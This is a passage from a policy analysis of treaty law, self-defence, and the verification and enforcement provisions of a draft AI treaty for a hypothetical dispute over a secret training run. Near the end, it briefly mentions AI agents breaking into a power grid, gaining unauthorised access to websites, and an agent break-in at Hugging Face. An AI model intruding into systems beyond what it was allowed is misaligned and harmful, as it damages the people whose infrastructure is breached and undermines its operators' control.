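Article 65 requires a state to tell the other parties what it plans to do and why, and normally to give them at least three months to object. If A gave notice on 10 April, it could suspend the treaty on 10 July, one day after the expected ruling and 11 days after B finished. If B objected, the two states would first have to look for a peaceful settlement. That could take over a year, since the convention's conciliation procedure becomes available only 12 months after the objection and does not produce a binding decision.

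The three-month notice period does not apply "in cases of special urgency", which the convention does not define. A could argue that a training run due to finish before the period ended was a clear example. But urgency would shorten only the notice, and A would still need to show that B had breached the treaty.

A state can act too early, as Hungary did in the Danube dispute. In May 1992 it gave six days' notice that it was ending its dam agreement with Czechoslovakia, because Czechoslovakia was building a channel to divert the river. The International Court of Justice held that the notice was premature, because building the channel was only preparation and the breach did not occur until Czechoslovakia diverted the water in October. By the same reasoning, A could not suspend an AI treaty because B was assembling chips, unless the treaty also restricted chip assembly.

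The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it, although it accepts that many of the convention's rules bind all states. An AI treaty would probably have its own withdrawal clause, as the ABM Treaty did, and that clause might not require proof of a breach.

### Self-defence and imminence

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, with an exception in Article 51 for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses force in self-defence must report this to the Security Council immediately, and its right to do so lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

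Lawyers disagree about how early a state may act in self-defence. On the strictest view, the attack must already have begun. Other lawyers also allow self-defence against an imminent attack, and cite the *Caroline* dispute. In 1837, British forces entered American territory and destroyed the *Caroline*, a ship supplying rebels in Canada. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, wrote that Britain would have to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

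*Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook on the use of force, distinguishes two kinds of early action. Anticipatory self-defence requires a state to be virtually certain when and where an attack will happen and who will carry it out. Preventive self-defence requires no such certainty, and its legal basis is much weaker. On 10 April, A has an estimate of when B will finish training, but no evidence that B plans to attack anyone.

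#### Could building an AI system qualify?

A treatise quoted in the legal journal JUSTICE makes the case for a broad right of self-defence, arguing that no state should have to await a first attack that might destroy its ability to resist. That concern would apply to a system that could disable A's defences. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that governments judging imminence should also consider the likely scale of the attack and whether they would have another chance to prevent it. His principles were about terrorist groups, but A could argue that the end of B's run was its last chance.

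Some legal scholars go further for AI built into weapons and other machines. They would let a state strike first against a hidden threat of serious force even if no attack is imminent, though they admit this is controversial. Article XII of *If Anyone Builds It* also invokes Article 51 to justify pre-emptive action against superintelligence.

Other scholars think AI makes little difference to the rules on when states may fight. In their view, AI is a way of making or carrying out decisions, and the legal question is still whether an armed attack is under way or imminent. States have always built weapons that could devastate their neighbours, and building them has not counted as an attack. Israel said it bombed the Osirak reactor in self-defence, but the Security Council condemned the raid as a clear violation of the Charter.

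The broad view would also allow B to attack A over A's own dangerous training run. Two states with advanced AI projects could each claim a legal right to bomb the other, and neither could tell from the law where the danger began. On the facts of this case, the narrower view is more convincing. A's argument would be much stronger if it had intercepted plans to use the finished system against its nuclear forces in July.

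Self-defence fits even less well if the danger is that B will lose control of its system, because B would not be attacking anyone. A could instead plead necessity, which can excuse a breach if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from "a grave and imminent peril". The International Court of Justice accepted in the Danube case that even a distant peril can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Hungary failed this test because the environmental damage it feared was too uncertain, and forecasts about AI would probably fail for the same reason. Necessity also cannot excuse an unlawful attack.

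These limits may do less to restrain the states most likely to be involved. In June 2025 the United States told the Security Council that its strikes on Iran were collective self-defence. As a permanent member, it could veto any resolution condemning them, and China has the same power.

### What A could do on 10 April

Applied to A's case, the rules give these dates:

| Step | What A would need | Earliest date | Effect on B's run |
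|---|---|---|---|
| Stop voluntary chip sales | Nothing | 10 April | None on chips B already has |
| Freeze B's assets as an urgent countermeasure | A demand to B, and a real breach | 10 April | Financial pressure |
| Obtain an interim order | A court with authority over both states | About 28 April | Stops it, if B obeys |
| Suspend the treaty | A material breach and notice | 10 July, or sooner if urgent | None |
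| Use force | An armed attack or, on a wider view, an imminent one | None on these facts | Might stop it |

A can therefore lawfully put pressure on B from the first day, if A is right about the breach. The interim order is the only lawful step in the table that could directly stop the run before 29 June, and it depends on B's cooperation.

An order could help A even if B ignored it. A guilty B would lose much more by obeying than an innocent B would, so refusal would be evidence of guilt and would help A persuade other governments to join in sanctions. Refusal wouldn't prove guilt, because some governments reject international orders on principle. In 1999, American officials argued that the LaGrand order was not binding, even though they had nothing to hide about the execution.

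## How does the most detailed draft AI agreement handle the time gap?

Under general international law, A has few ways to stop B in time, so an AI treaty would have to provide its own. The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues at MIRI includes a complaint procedure with shorter time limits than those in older treaties, and a right to use force when a party cannot wait for that procedure to finish. Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration for future negotiators, describe many of its numbers as guesses, and leave much of the detail to annexes not yet written.

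### A complaint, step by step

Under Article XI, a party with a concern about another party first raises it with that party. It also informs the Executive Council, which governs the agreement, and the Director-General, who runs the technical body that does the daily work. The other party has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. Scher and colleagues chose the shorter limit because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

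If the explanation does not satisfy A, A can ask the Council to help settle the matter. The Council may share what it knows, have the technical body collect documents, hold closed technical sessions or call a challenge inspection. Once the Council calls an inspection, B must open the site within 24 hours. Until then, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. That would make it hard for B to drive away with racks of chips but wouldn't stop B from sending a model's weights out over a cable.

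If the Council decides that B broke the agreement, it can order extra monitoring or restrictions, make B give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend Protective Actions, the draft's name for measures up to military force.

Scher and colleagues hope the procedure is fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling before they take Protective Actions. But they accept that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions" it considers necessary for its security.

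The short limits would help most if a company on B's territory had started the run without the government's knowledge. Article IV obliges a party that discovers such a run to report and halt it, so A's complaint could end the matter within five days, without a ruling.

### The stages without a time limit

Only the acknowledgement, the explanation and the opening of the site have time limits, which add up to six days. Articles X and XI set no limit for the Council's decision to call an inspection, the inspection itself or the ruling, which are the stages most likely to take weeks. Article III, which sets out how the Council works, sets no limits for these stages either. Its only short limit is that emergency changes to the technical rules lapse after 30 days.

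*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, another version of the agreement, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It has the same limits of 36 hours, five days and 24 hours, and adds a rule that the Council must vote if it cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. The rule probably doesn't cover inspections or rulings, though it would be very useful in a dispute. It appears in a paragraph about changes to technical definitions and refers to accepting or rejecting "the changes".

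The website says the people who wrote it are "not well-versed in international law", so the missing limits may just be an oversight that negotiators could fix with a sentence or two. But the Chemical Weapons Convention, which professionals drafted, also has no deadline for deciding whether a state broke the rules. Governments may not want to commit to judging a powerful state by a fixed date.

### Can the accused block its own inspection?

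In the November draft, the Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. A challenge inspection needs their consensus, as does any other decision to do something new. The text doesn't require a member to step aside when it is under suspicion, so either country can block an inspection of itself.

B could also block a finding that it broke the agreement, because that needs consensus too. The Council may admit more members later, but each new member would have the same veto and might use it to protect an ally. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote on an inspection.

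Even with the Council's approval, both B, as the inspected party, and the party that asked for the inspection would have to approve the inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of approved inspectors, which should prevent a long argument when an inspection is requested, but only if both states had agreed on enough names beforehand.

Scher and colleagues chose the veto deliberately, because they think no agreement could work without both the United States and China, and that neither would join one that harmed its security. They also want few members so that the Council can change the rules quickly. This arrangement could work very well in a dispute about a third country, since the two governments can call an inspection in an afternoon if they agree.

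For disputes between the United States and China, the draft relies less on the Council than on each country watching the other. Article X has each run its own verification effort and requires the technical body to give both countries everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. Either country could therefore be quite sure about the other's conduct without an inspection, but it would still lack a ruling to show anyone else.

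The duty to share everything may also discourage informants. Suppose an engineer in B reports a secret training run to the technical body. Another part of Article X requires the body to protect the engineer's identity, but B is entitled to all the information the body receives, and the details of the report could easily reveal who wrote it. The text doesn't establish which rule takes precedence. A cautious engineer would go straight to A's government, which Article X also allows, but other states might find evidence from A's intelligence service less convincing.

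*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would remove the veto over inspections. Its 15-member Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and 10 members that the other parties help elect for two-year terms. Eight votes are enough to approve an inspection. B could vote against an inspection and lobby its friends to do the same, but could not stop it alone. The Council needs 10 members present to decide anything, so B could also try to persuade five others to stay away with it.

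This rule is better for A, as long as B signs the treaty and obeys the vote. A great power might do neither if eight other governments could send inspectors into its military data centres. The alternative, though, is a procedure that the strongest states can block.

### Switching off chips that nobody can check

The complaint procedure would be too slow to stop a violation at a large declared data centre. With 10,000 H100s, B could pass the draft's training ceiling in 28 hours, eight hours before it had to acknowledge a complaint.

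The draft relies on inspectors already at declared sites. A training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP cannot start until American and Chinese inspectors at the site have approved it in writing, and either side can refuse. The technical body can also order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities during training. In the website's version, a run may go ahead if the agency has not answered within 30 days, though the agency can extend this deadline. The November draft has no such default, so a slow decision delays the developer rather than the state worried about the run.

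Article VII applies the same principle to all the chips at declared sites by requiring operators to switch off any whose use the technical body cannot verify. B's operators must therefore switch off chips if nobody can show that the chips aren't being used to train a forbidden model, even if A cannot prove that they are.

In an ordinary dispute, B benefits from delay because its run continues while the experts argue. The draft agreement stops the run first, which gives the owner of the idle chips a reason to help the experts finish. In the time condition, *T* stops running out while the chips are off.

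The rule is also fairly cheap when the suspicion is wrong. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 10,000 would cost roughly $310 million. If they last four years, a month without power wastes about $6.5 million of that price, and the owner also loses whatever the chips would have earned. This is a serious loss for a company, but the chips still work afterwards, unlike after an air strike.

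The rule has gaps even at declared sites. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, so B could apparently refuse to switch off its own chips, though A would see the refusal immediately. Article VII also allows more automatic monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sites that matter to national security. A government that wanted to cheat at a declared site would have good reason to choose one of these.

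A hidden site has no inspector to raise a doubt and no operator to receive the order. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the treaty, Scher (2025) warned that the United States and China might each set aside some chips before monitoring began and assign a few top scientists to a secret project.

A hidden site does make a violation easier for A to prove once inspectors find it, because any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared facility breaks Article V, whatever it is computing. Inspectors who find 100 connected chips in an undeclared building can establish a violation by counting them, without weeks of expert review to work out what the chips did. The Council might still want to know that before choosing a severe remedy.

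A medium-sized hidden cluster would be the hardest case for the draft, because it works quickly and has no inspectors. With 1,000 H100s, B would need only 12 days, and the stages with time limits would take up half of that time.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that allowing chips to exist at all makes breakout too quick. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed to break out. The draft keeps the chips so that people can keep using today's AI, and it lets the Council cap yearly chip production to stop countries from stockpiling.

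### What a party may do by force

Article XII allows Protective Actions when there is "credible evidence" that a state or group is developing or deploying superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. These actions can include hacking, seizing chips, and military attacks on AI hardware, and a party may also take them against states outside the agreement. Their legal basis is the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which may not cover them.

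The action must be necessary and proportionate, and should be a last resort. Sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council should normally come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". In his talk, Scher described a similar progression, from extra inspections to sanctions to destroying AI infrastructure.

A party that acts must publish a statement explaining its purpose, the activities and assets it is targeting, and what would make it stop. It can delay the statement for as long as security requires. It may not use the action to seize territory or change a government, and it must limit harm to civilians where practical. The action must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when the target has verifiably given up or destroyed the chips, or when the acting party decides that the threat has passed.

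The other parties promise not to retaliate against a measured action or punish it with sanctions. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards. If it finds that an action was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can use the same remedies as for any other violation.

#### The case that this restrains states

States have bombed and sabotaged weapons programmes without any such article. Scher and colleagues note that similar agreements usually leave the threat of force unspoken. They think that stating the threat openly deters cheating better and is also a chance to limit it.

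Some of those limits could matter in a crisis. If A attacks B's data centre without explanation, B may think A wants to overthrow its government and respond accordingly. If A names the one building it is targeting and says what would end the attack, B has a way to end it. The opening attack on Iran in February 2026, which killed its supreme leader, would be very hard to fit within Article XII.

The duty to publish also conflicts with the secret sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues favour. B would eventually learn that A had damaged its chips, and why, unless A used the security exception to delay its statement indefinitely. Knowing this would make B less likely to blame the wrong country or mistake the damage for a fault.

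#### The case that this licenses them

The exception for time-sensitive situations could cover almost every serious case. Training runs can finish in days, and A will rarely know how many days are left. If A says it had no time for sanctions, B will struggle to prove otherwise.

A does not have to make a complaint either, let alone wait for a ruling. Article I describes dispute resolution as a way to minimise unnecessary Protective Actions, but Article XII does not require a party to use it first. Article XII does list measures to try first, including visa bans, but inspections are not on the list.

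A also judges its own evidence. The draft doesn't define "credible", so A could claim that a 30% chance of guilt was enough. A would not have to show that B wanted superintelligence, because the draft presumes that intent. B could argue that bombing was disproportionate if the run would only have produced a model like those already on the internet, but it would be making that argument after the attack.

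The later review is a weak check on the two strongest members, the United States and China, because a finding against either would need that country's own consent as long as the Council works by consensus. Other states would face a real penalty if the United States and China agreed that those states had acted wrongly.

The promise not to retaliate is meant to prevent a wider war, but it also reduces what an attacker expects to lose. In the earlier model, with a 30% chance that B was guilty and a loss of 100 from acting, A should wait for a ruling if it will come within 10.6 days. If A believed the promise and its expected loss fell to 50, that limit would drop to 3.9 days. A would then do better to act than to wait out the five days B has to explain itself.

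Scher and colleagues could reply that a threat to attack is more believable when the attack is easier to justify, so fewer states would start forbidden runs. That may be true of open projects, but a government that expects to keep its project secret has less reason to care how easily others could justify an attack.

The precedents in the draft include the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the attacks on Iran in June 2025. After both, inspectors lost most or all of their access. If A bombed one of B's data centres, B might expel the inspectors from all the others, and A would lose the monitoring that the rest of the agreement depends on.

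As it stands, Article XII would probably do more to justify an attack between the United States and China than to prevent one. The attacker decides when the exception applies and can veto a finding against itself. A government that was undecided, or needed its allies' support, could use the article as a justification, though one that had already decided to attack would not need it. The article would restrain weaker states more, because they would have to answer to a Council they do not control.

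### Leaving the agreement

A might prefer to leave the treaty and start its own project. Under Article XV, it would have to give 12 months' notice and explain that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. During the notice period, it would have to hand over or disable its covered chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It would still be subject to Protective Actions after it left.

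Finke recommends four months for almost the opposite reason, so that members are free to resume training by about the time an outsider could finish a competing data centre. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the right to withdraw.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days. If A gave notice on 10 April, the three rules would release it on these dates:

| Rule | Notice | A is free to leave |
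|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 90 days | 9 July |
| Finke's proposal | 4 months | 10 August |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | 10 April the following year |

B would finish on 29 June, before any of them. A shorter notice period would help A somewhat, but it would also help any state that wanted to leave in order to race. Four months is already fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study that Finke cites.

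The MIRI draft removes most of the benefit of leaving, since a state without chips cannot race. A state that fears falling behind might therefore breach the agreement secretly instead of leaving lawfully. The rule also depends on the leaving state cooperating for a year, which Scher and colleagues concede is difficult. They note that sanctions did not stop North Korea's weapons programme after it left the NPT.

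### The dispute between A and B, day by day

Suppose A and B have both joined the MIRI agreement. B secretly trains a model on about 100 H100s in an undeclared building from 1 March to 29 June. A becomes suspicious on 10 April and complains that morning.

B acknowledges the complaint on the evening of 11 April. On 15 April it says that the building is an ordinary office. A does not believe this and asks for an inspection the same day. Suppose the Council agrees at once and the inspectors get in on 16 April. Suppose also that they spend four days there, slightly longer than the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

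How long a ruling takes depends on what the Council wants to know. If it only needs to know that B had an undeclared cluster, the inspectors can count the chips and the Council can rule the next day. If the Council insists on knowing what B was training, the experts may need the 40 days from the original example, and the Council may take another 15 to decide. As before, the response needs 20 days to take effect.

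| Step | Limit in the draft | Counting chips is enough | Experts must study the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| B acknowledges | 36 hours | 11 April | 11 April |
| B explains | 5 days | 15 April | 15 April |
| Council calls an inspection | None | 15 April | 15 April |
| Inspectors get in | 24 hours | 16 April | 16 April |
| Inspection ends | None | 20 April | 20 April |
| Expert review ends | None | Not needed | 30 May |
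| Council rules | None | 21 April | 14 June |
| Response takes effect | None | 11 May | 4 July |

The quicker dispute ends 49 days before B would have finished, and the slower one ends five days too late. A can safely wait only if the ruling comes before 9 June, which leaves just under 54 days for all the stages that have no time limit. On 10 April, A cannot know whether the Council will take 5 days or 60.

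Article X also seems to let A request the inspection on the first day, without waiting for B's explanation. If the Council agreed immediately, inspectors could enter on 11 April. That would save five days and give B less time to move the chips.

But if B has a seat on the Council, it can refuse consent on 15 April, which ends the formal procedure. A still has 75 days by its own estimate, enough for some weeks of sanctions. Appealing to the Security Council would help little if B could veto that too. As June approached, A could say that the situation had become time-sensitive and begin Protective Actions. Since A can only guess when B will finish, it would be tempted to begin them well before June.

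B's answer to the request would be evidence of whether it was guilty. Suppose a guilty B would refuse an inspection nine times out of ten, and an innocent B would refuse three times out of ten to protect its secrets. If A put the chance that B was guilty at 30% on 10 April, a refusal would raise it to about 56%, and consent would lower it to about 6%.

In the earlier model, if no ruling is expected, acting is the better choice once the chance that B is guilty exceeds 10%. If B consented to inspection, that chance would fall below 10% before the inspectors had looked at anything. If B refused, A would have a strong case for attacking, based on its own figures, but B would be innocent in about 44% of such cases.

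## Which other design features would reduce the pressure to act alone?

An obvious repair to the MIRI draft is to set time limits for the stages that have none. If the Council had to rule within ten days, it would usually be safe for A to wait. But fast rulings are likely to be less accurate. Suppose a ten-day review correctly finds against nine guilty states in ten, and wrongly finds against one innocent state in five. If there is a 30% chance that B is guilty before the review, about a third of the findings against B would be mistaken. A longer review that was right 95% of the time, whether B was guilty or innocent, would cut that to about one in nine.

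A treaty could have both, with an early finding that allows only reversible steps and a later one for anything permanent. Drafters could also leave the ruling slow and change another part of the time condition, by helping A notice a violation sooner, making the response faster, or lengthening the time B needs to finish the model.

### Monitoring chips all the time

Under the older treaties, inspectors come to a suspected site after somebody requests an inspection, whereas continuous monitoring equipment is already in the data centre when the suspicion arises. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes one such design. Taps on the network cables capture the data that chips exchange, and the operator commits in advance to records of the chips' work that it cannot later alter. Verifiers then pick records at random and check them on computers with no outside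 connection. The evidence is detailed enough to link each pass of data through a model to a particular chip and time, so verifiers can distinguish training from ordinary use.

Random checks can expose a forbidden run quickly, because B can make the run harder to find only by making it slower. Suppose each record covers one hour of one chip's work, and verifiers check 100 records a day at a site with 10,000 H100s. If B used the whole site, the run would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours, but verifiers would detect it from the first record they checked. If B used 1% of the chips and disguised their work, the run would take 117 days, and verifiers would have a 95% chance of finding a false record within three days.

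If A had learned of B's run after three days instead of 40, the total in the original example would have fallen from 150 days to 113, a week less than the length of the run. If the records had also replaced the 25-day inspection, the total would have fallen to 88 days. These reductions are possible only if the taps capture everything and all of B's chips are at monitored sites.

In a November 2026 paper, Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to verification. They call these oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and consider them complementary. Governments would first turn a broad goal into a checkable claim, such as "this site trained no model above the ceiling in May". Finding arrangements that both countries accept will take contact with officials and companies, as well as the research and testing mentioned earlier.

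Other work gives a rough idea of how ready each approach is, if the three labels mean what they seem to:

- Oversight by people could start soonest, since audits, interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) warns that reports by developers about themselves, which many current rules rely on, do not replace outside checks.
- Proofs are further off. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone confirm a claim without seeing the data behind it, but the low-trust design keeps such proofs as a tentative second plan in case they mature.
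- Infrastructure is mixed. Network taps are fairly simple, while secure features inside chips may not be ready until somewhere between 2028 and 2032, on the estimates given earlier.

Baker recommends building an incomplete system early, with the legal powers to close its gaps quickly once governments want to. That seems sensible here, because waiting for perfect tools would leave A with no monitoring in the meantime.

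#### Access also exposes secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because the access a state needs to verify that its rival is complying can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. When no level of access is both enough for one side and safe for the other, the two states go on arming, even if both would rather stop.

Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applies this to AI in *Proving the Negative*. He notes that one data centre may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. A monitor checking whether a training run stayed below the limit might also learn how fast B can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which buildings do secret work.

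That knowledge would help A plan an attack. In the decision model, if the knowledge cut A's cost of acting from 100 to 50, the longest wait A should accept at 30% suspicion would fall from 10.6 days to 3.9 days. So monitoring that makes A less suspicious of B could also make A quicker to act on whatever suspicion remains. States have reason to fear that monitoring will be misused, since American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

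Several proposals aim to let states verify compliance without revealing secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the University of Oxford, suggests special verification hardware in data centres and a shared data centre that both sides have checked. The shared site would analyse private data and release only the result. Lawfare explains that with such techniques, one state could be certain that the right program had run on the right data without seeing the data.

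Daley wants B to be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, a property he calls "filterability". He thinks nobody has shown that this would work against a determined state. One experiment he cites measured and reduced leaks in six verification tasks, but these were much narrower than verifying a whole treaty. Even a series of yes-or-no answers could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and A could store the answers and analyse them years later with better AI.

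He also expects these problems to make each other worse. B fears spying and restricts its data, which leaves A less certain. Politicians in A who dislike the treaty use that uncertainty to demand more access, which makes B more afraid of spying. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, although it should still help two governments that already want one.

#### Inspectors cannot prove that nothing is hidden

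B might have undeclared sites, however well its declared sites are monitored. Daley argues that verification will never prove that nothing is hidden, and that governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from the seismologists. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that would have required inspections.

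A may not need proof, though. Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance that B has a hidden site, and a search would find such a site four times out of five. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 8%. In the decision model, acting is better than waiting only when the chance is above 10%, so A should keep waiting even if any ruling would come too late.

That reassurance no longer holds if A's leaders fear a much larger loss. If they put it at 10,000 instead of 1,000, acting looks better once their doubt exceeds 1%, and 8% is far above that.

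Daley proposes agreeing on the tests early. A panel that both sides trust would try out the likely methods of cheating, and publish how often it caught them and how uncertain the results were. Opponents could still object, but they would find it harder to raise a new hypothetical way of cheating each time a treaty was close to agreement. Scientists from many countries did something like this for the nuclear test ban, but it took two decades, which Daley thinks is far too slow for AI.

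### Chips that need permission to keep running

Monitoring might reveal a forbidden run within hours, but somebody would still have to stop it before it passed the ceiling.

A chip could instead carry a digitally signed licence, valid for a fixed time or number of operations. A secure part of the chip would check the licence and shut the chip down when it expired. Several parties could share the power to sign licences. Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed this kind of shared control over risky training runs in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A licensed chip would stop unless its licence was renewed, so the switch-off would not depend on B's operators obeying a rule, as it does in the MIRI draft.

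The length of the licence determines how much computing a site could do after A refused to renew it. If the licence lasted 24 hours, 10,000 H100s could perform at most 8.5 × 10²³ more operations, slightly less than the 10²⁴ ceiling. A week-long licence would allow six times the ceiling. A site with 100,000 chips could exceed the ceiling within a day, so its licence would have to limit operations instead of hours.

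In the time condition, the response would take at most a day instead of 20, and A would not have to wait for a ruling first. A would still be acting alone when it refused to sign, but the agreement would allow it, and A could do it without breaking anything. If A turned out to be wrong, B could restart its chips the same afternoon.

But refusing might be too easy. If A lost only 5 by refusing in the decision model, and a ruling would come too late, A should refuse whenever it thought B more than 0.5% likely to be guilty. At that level of suspicion, 199 of every 200 stops would be against an innocent state.

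The number of signatures a licence needs therefore matters a lot. Suppose A, B and the treaty's technical body each hold a key. If all three must sign, either state can shut down the other's data centres, including those that serve banks and hospitals, by refusing to sign during a quarrel about tariffs. If any two signatures are enough, A cannot do this alone, but B can keep its chips running with the technical body's support even if A objects. The second rule looks safer to governments that fear blackmail, though it makes the technical body's key a very attractive target for theft.

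B would also have the chips in its own buildings, where its engineers could try to defeat the lock. China is already wary of this kind of foreign control. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the company's H20 chips could be tracked or shut down from abroad. Nvidia said that they could not, and that building in such a switch would help hackers. China may also come to rely on its own chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the US Treasury Secretary as saying that China was ordering few H200 chips while it tried to develop its own supply. Each government would then need to be sure that the other's factories were putting the lock into every chip.

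### Limiting the number of chips

A treaty can also lengthen breakout time directly by limiting chip stocks and production, much as the Iran deal limited centrifuges. The MIRI draft's cap on yearly chip production would do some of this.

In the original example, A needed 150 days for detection, procedure and response. If the ceiling were 10²⁶ FLOP, B could have up to about 7,800 H100s and still take 150 days to reach it, but if the ceiling were 10²⁴, B could have only 78, fewer than some universities own. Limits on chip stocks can therefore give a slow procedure enough time only if the treaty also allows fairly large training runs. The biggest AI companies already have hundreds of thousands of chips, so even a limit of 7,800 would mean dismantling most existing chips or locking them into other work.

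The time gained would also shrink as training methods improved. At the rate given earlier, a 117-day project would take only 39 days on the same chips a year later. Even if chip production stopped altogether, the project would take only 52 days, assuming that chips last four years and a quarter of them wear out in the first year. The cap would therefore need to be combined with the draft's ban on AI research, and compliance with that ban is much harder to check than a factory's output.

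Governments would also argue about how many chips each country could keep. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes President Trump's claim in September that the United States led China by at least a year. China would be formally accepting that lead if both countries kept the same share of their current chips, while the United States would have to give up far more if both kept the same number. The 1922 naval treaty gave Japan three-fifths of the American and British tonnage in large warships, and Japanese resentment of that ratio helped end the treaty.

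For now, the United States limits China's access to chips without a treaty. The Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again on 16 November 2026, including those on computing power that Chinese customers rent abroad. These controls may lengthen China's breakout time but not America's, so they give China no reason to feel safer about waiting.

Any cap on chips makes hidden chips more valuable. If everyone has a million chips, a secret cluster of 1,000 hardly matters, but if everyone has 5,000, the same cluster could decide who finishes first.

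### A standstill that starts with the complaint

The interim orders described earlier need a court with authority over both states and judges willing to act. A treaty could instead make the pause automatic. When A complained, B would have to save its work and stop the suspected run until the treaty's members voted to let it continue. The MIRI draft has no general rule of this kind. Daley asks for a looser system, with a rapid challenge process and consequences that escalate in steps, from closer inspection to the loss of market access.

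In the original example, a standstill would stop B's run on 10 April with 80 days left. The ruling would still come on 9 July, but there would be much less reason to rush it, because the run would not advance while the experts took their full 40 days. If the council cleared B, the run would finish on 27 September, 90 days late. Leaving 10,000 H100s idle for those 90 days would cost B about $19 million of the chips' useful life, plus whatever it had hoped to earn.

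A would be tempted to complain even without a real suspicion. Four 90-day complaints a year would keep B's project stopped almost permanently.

American law on government contracts has a similar rule, and the temptation to misuse it seems manageable. A company that loses a contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office, an agency of Congress. If it protests soon enough, the government must normally suspend the contract while the office decides, which takes up to 100 days. RAND researchers found in 2018 that companies protested fewer than 0.3% of Defense Department contracts. But a company has reason not to annoy a customer it hopes to sell to again, whereas A might be glad to annoy B.

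Drafters could discourage false complaints by requiring the complaining state to pay a deposit, which would go to the accused state if the council found no violation. They could instead require the complaining state to stop its own largest training runs for as long as the accused state's runs were stopped. This would also reduce the fear that the other side will get ahead during the talks. But it would not restrain a state with no large runs of its own, so a state that had them could ask a small ally to complain in its place.

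The vote to lift the standstill needs just as much care. In a Council of two members that decides by consensus, A could keep B's project stopped for years by refusing to lift it. Leaving both A and B out of the vote, as the chemical convention does for votes on inspections, would prevent this. Ending the standstill automatically after, say, 60 days would also prevent it, but would give A a reason to use force before day 60, while B's work was still frozen.

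A standstill also works only if B obeys. By 10 April, B would have finished a third of the run and saved it in a file, which it could copy to a hidden site. If the whole project were secret, B would say there was nothing to stop. The rule is most useful at declared data centres, where monitors or licensed chips could confirm that the work had paused.

### Incident channels

Some disputes may start with an accident. If AI agents from B broke into A's power grid, A would need to know quickly whether B's government had sent them. A channel with agreed notification times could give A an answer in hours, whereas an ordinary request for clarification might take ten days.

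The United States and China announced the channel in September 2026 after about eight hours of talks in New York between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng, according to The Tribune. At the same time, the two countries set up an AI dialogue, which was due to meet by November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

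Neither government has published a threshold for using the channel. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. The Tribune compares the channel with the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, when both sides could at least recognize a nuclear incident. An investor quoted by The Straits Times wondered whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer the call.

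Experts interviewed by VOA suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a higher threshold, serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that closed a hospital. If the Hugging Face break-in had crossed the border, it would clearly have met Triolo's threshold but might not have met Chan's.

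Triolo also noted that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them. A government cannot warn another about an incident it does not yet know about. California's reporting rule, for example, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

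A notification deadline would also have to run from the right moment. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its agents on the day it connected them to the break-in, so it would easily have met a 24-hour rule, but the break-in had begun nine days earlier. It would help more to have a second rule that gave B a fixed time, after A reported an attack, to make its companies search their records and reply.

#### What the November exchange produced

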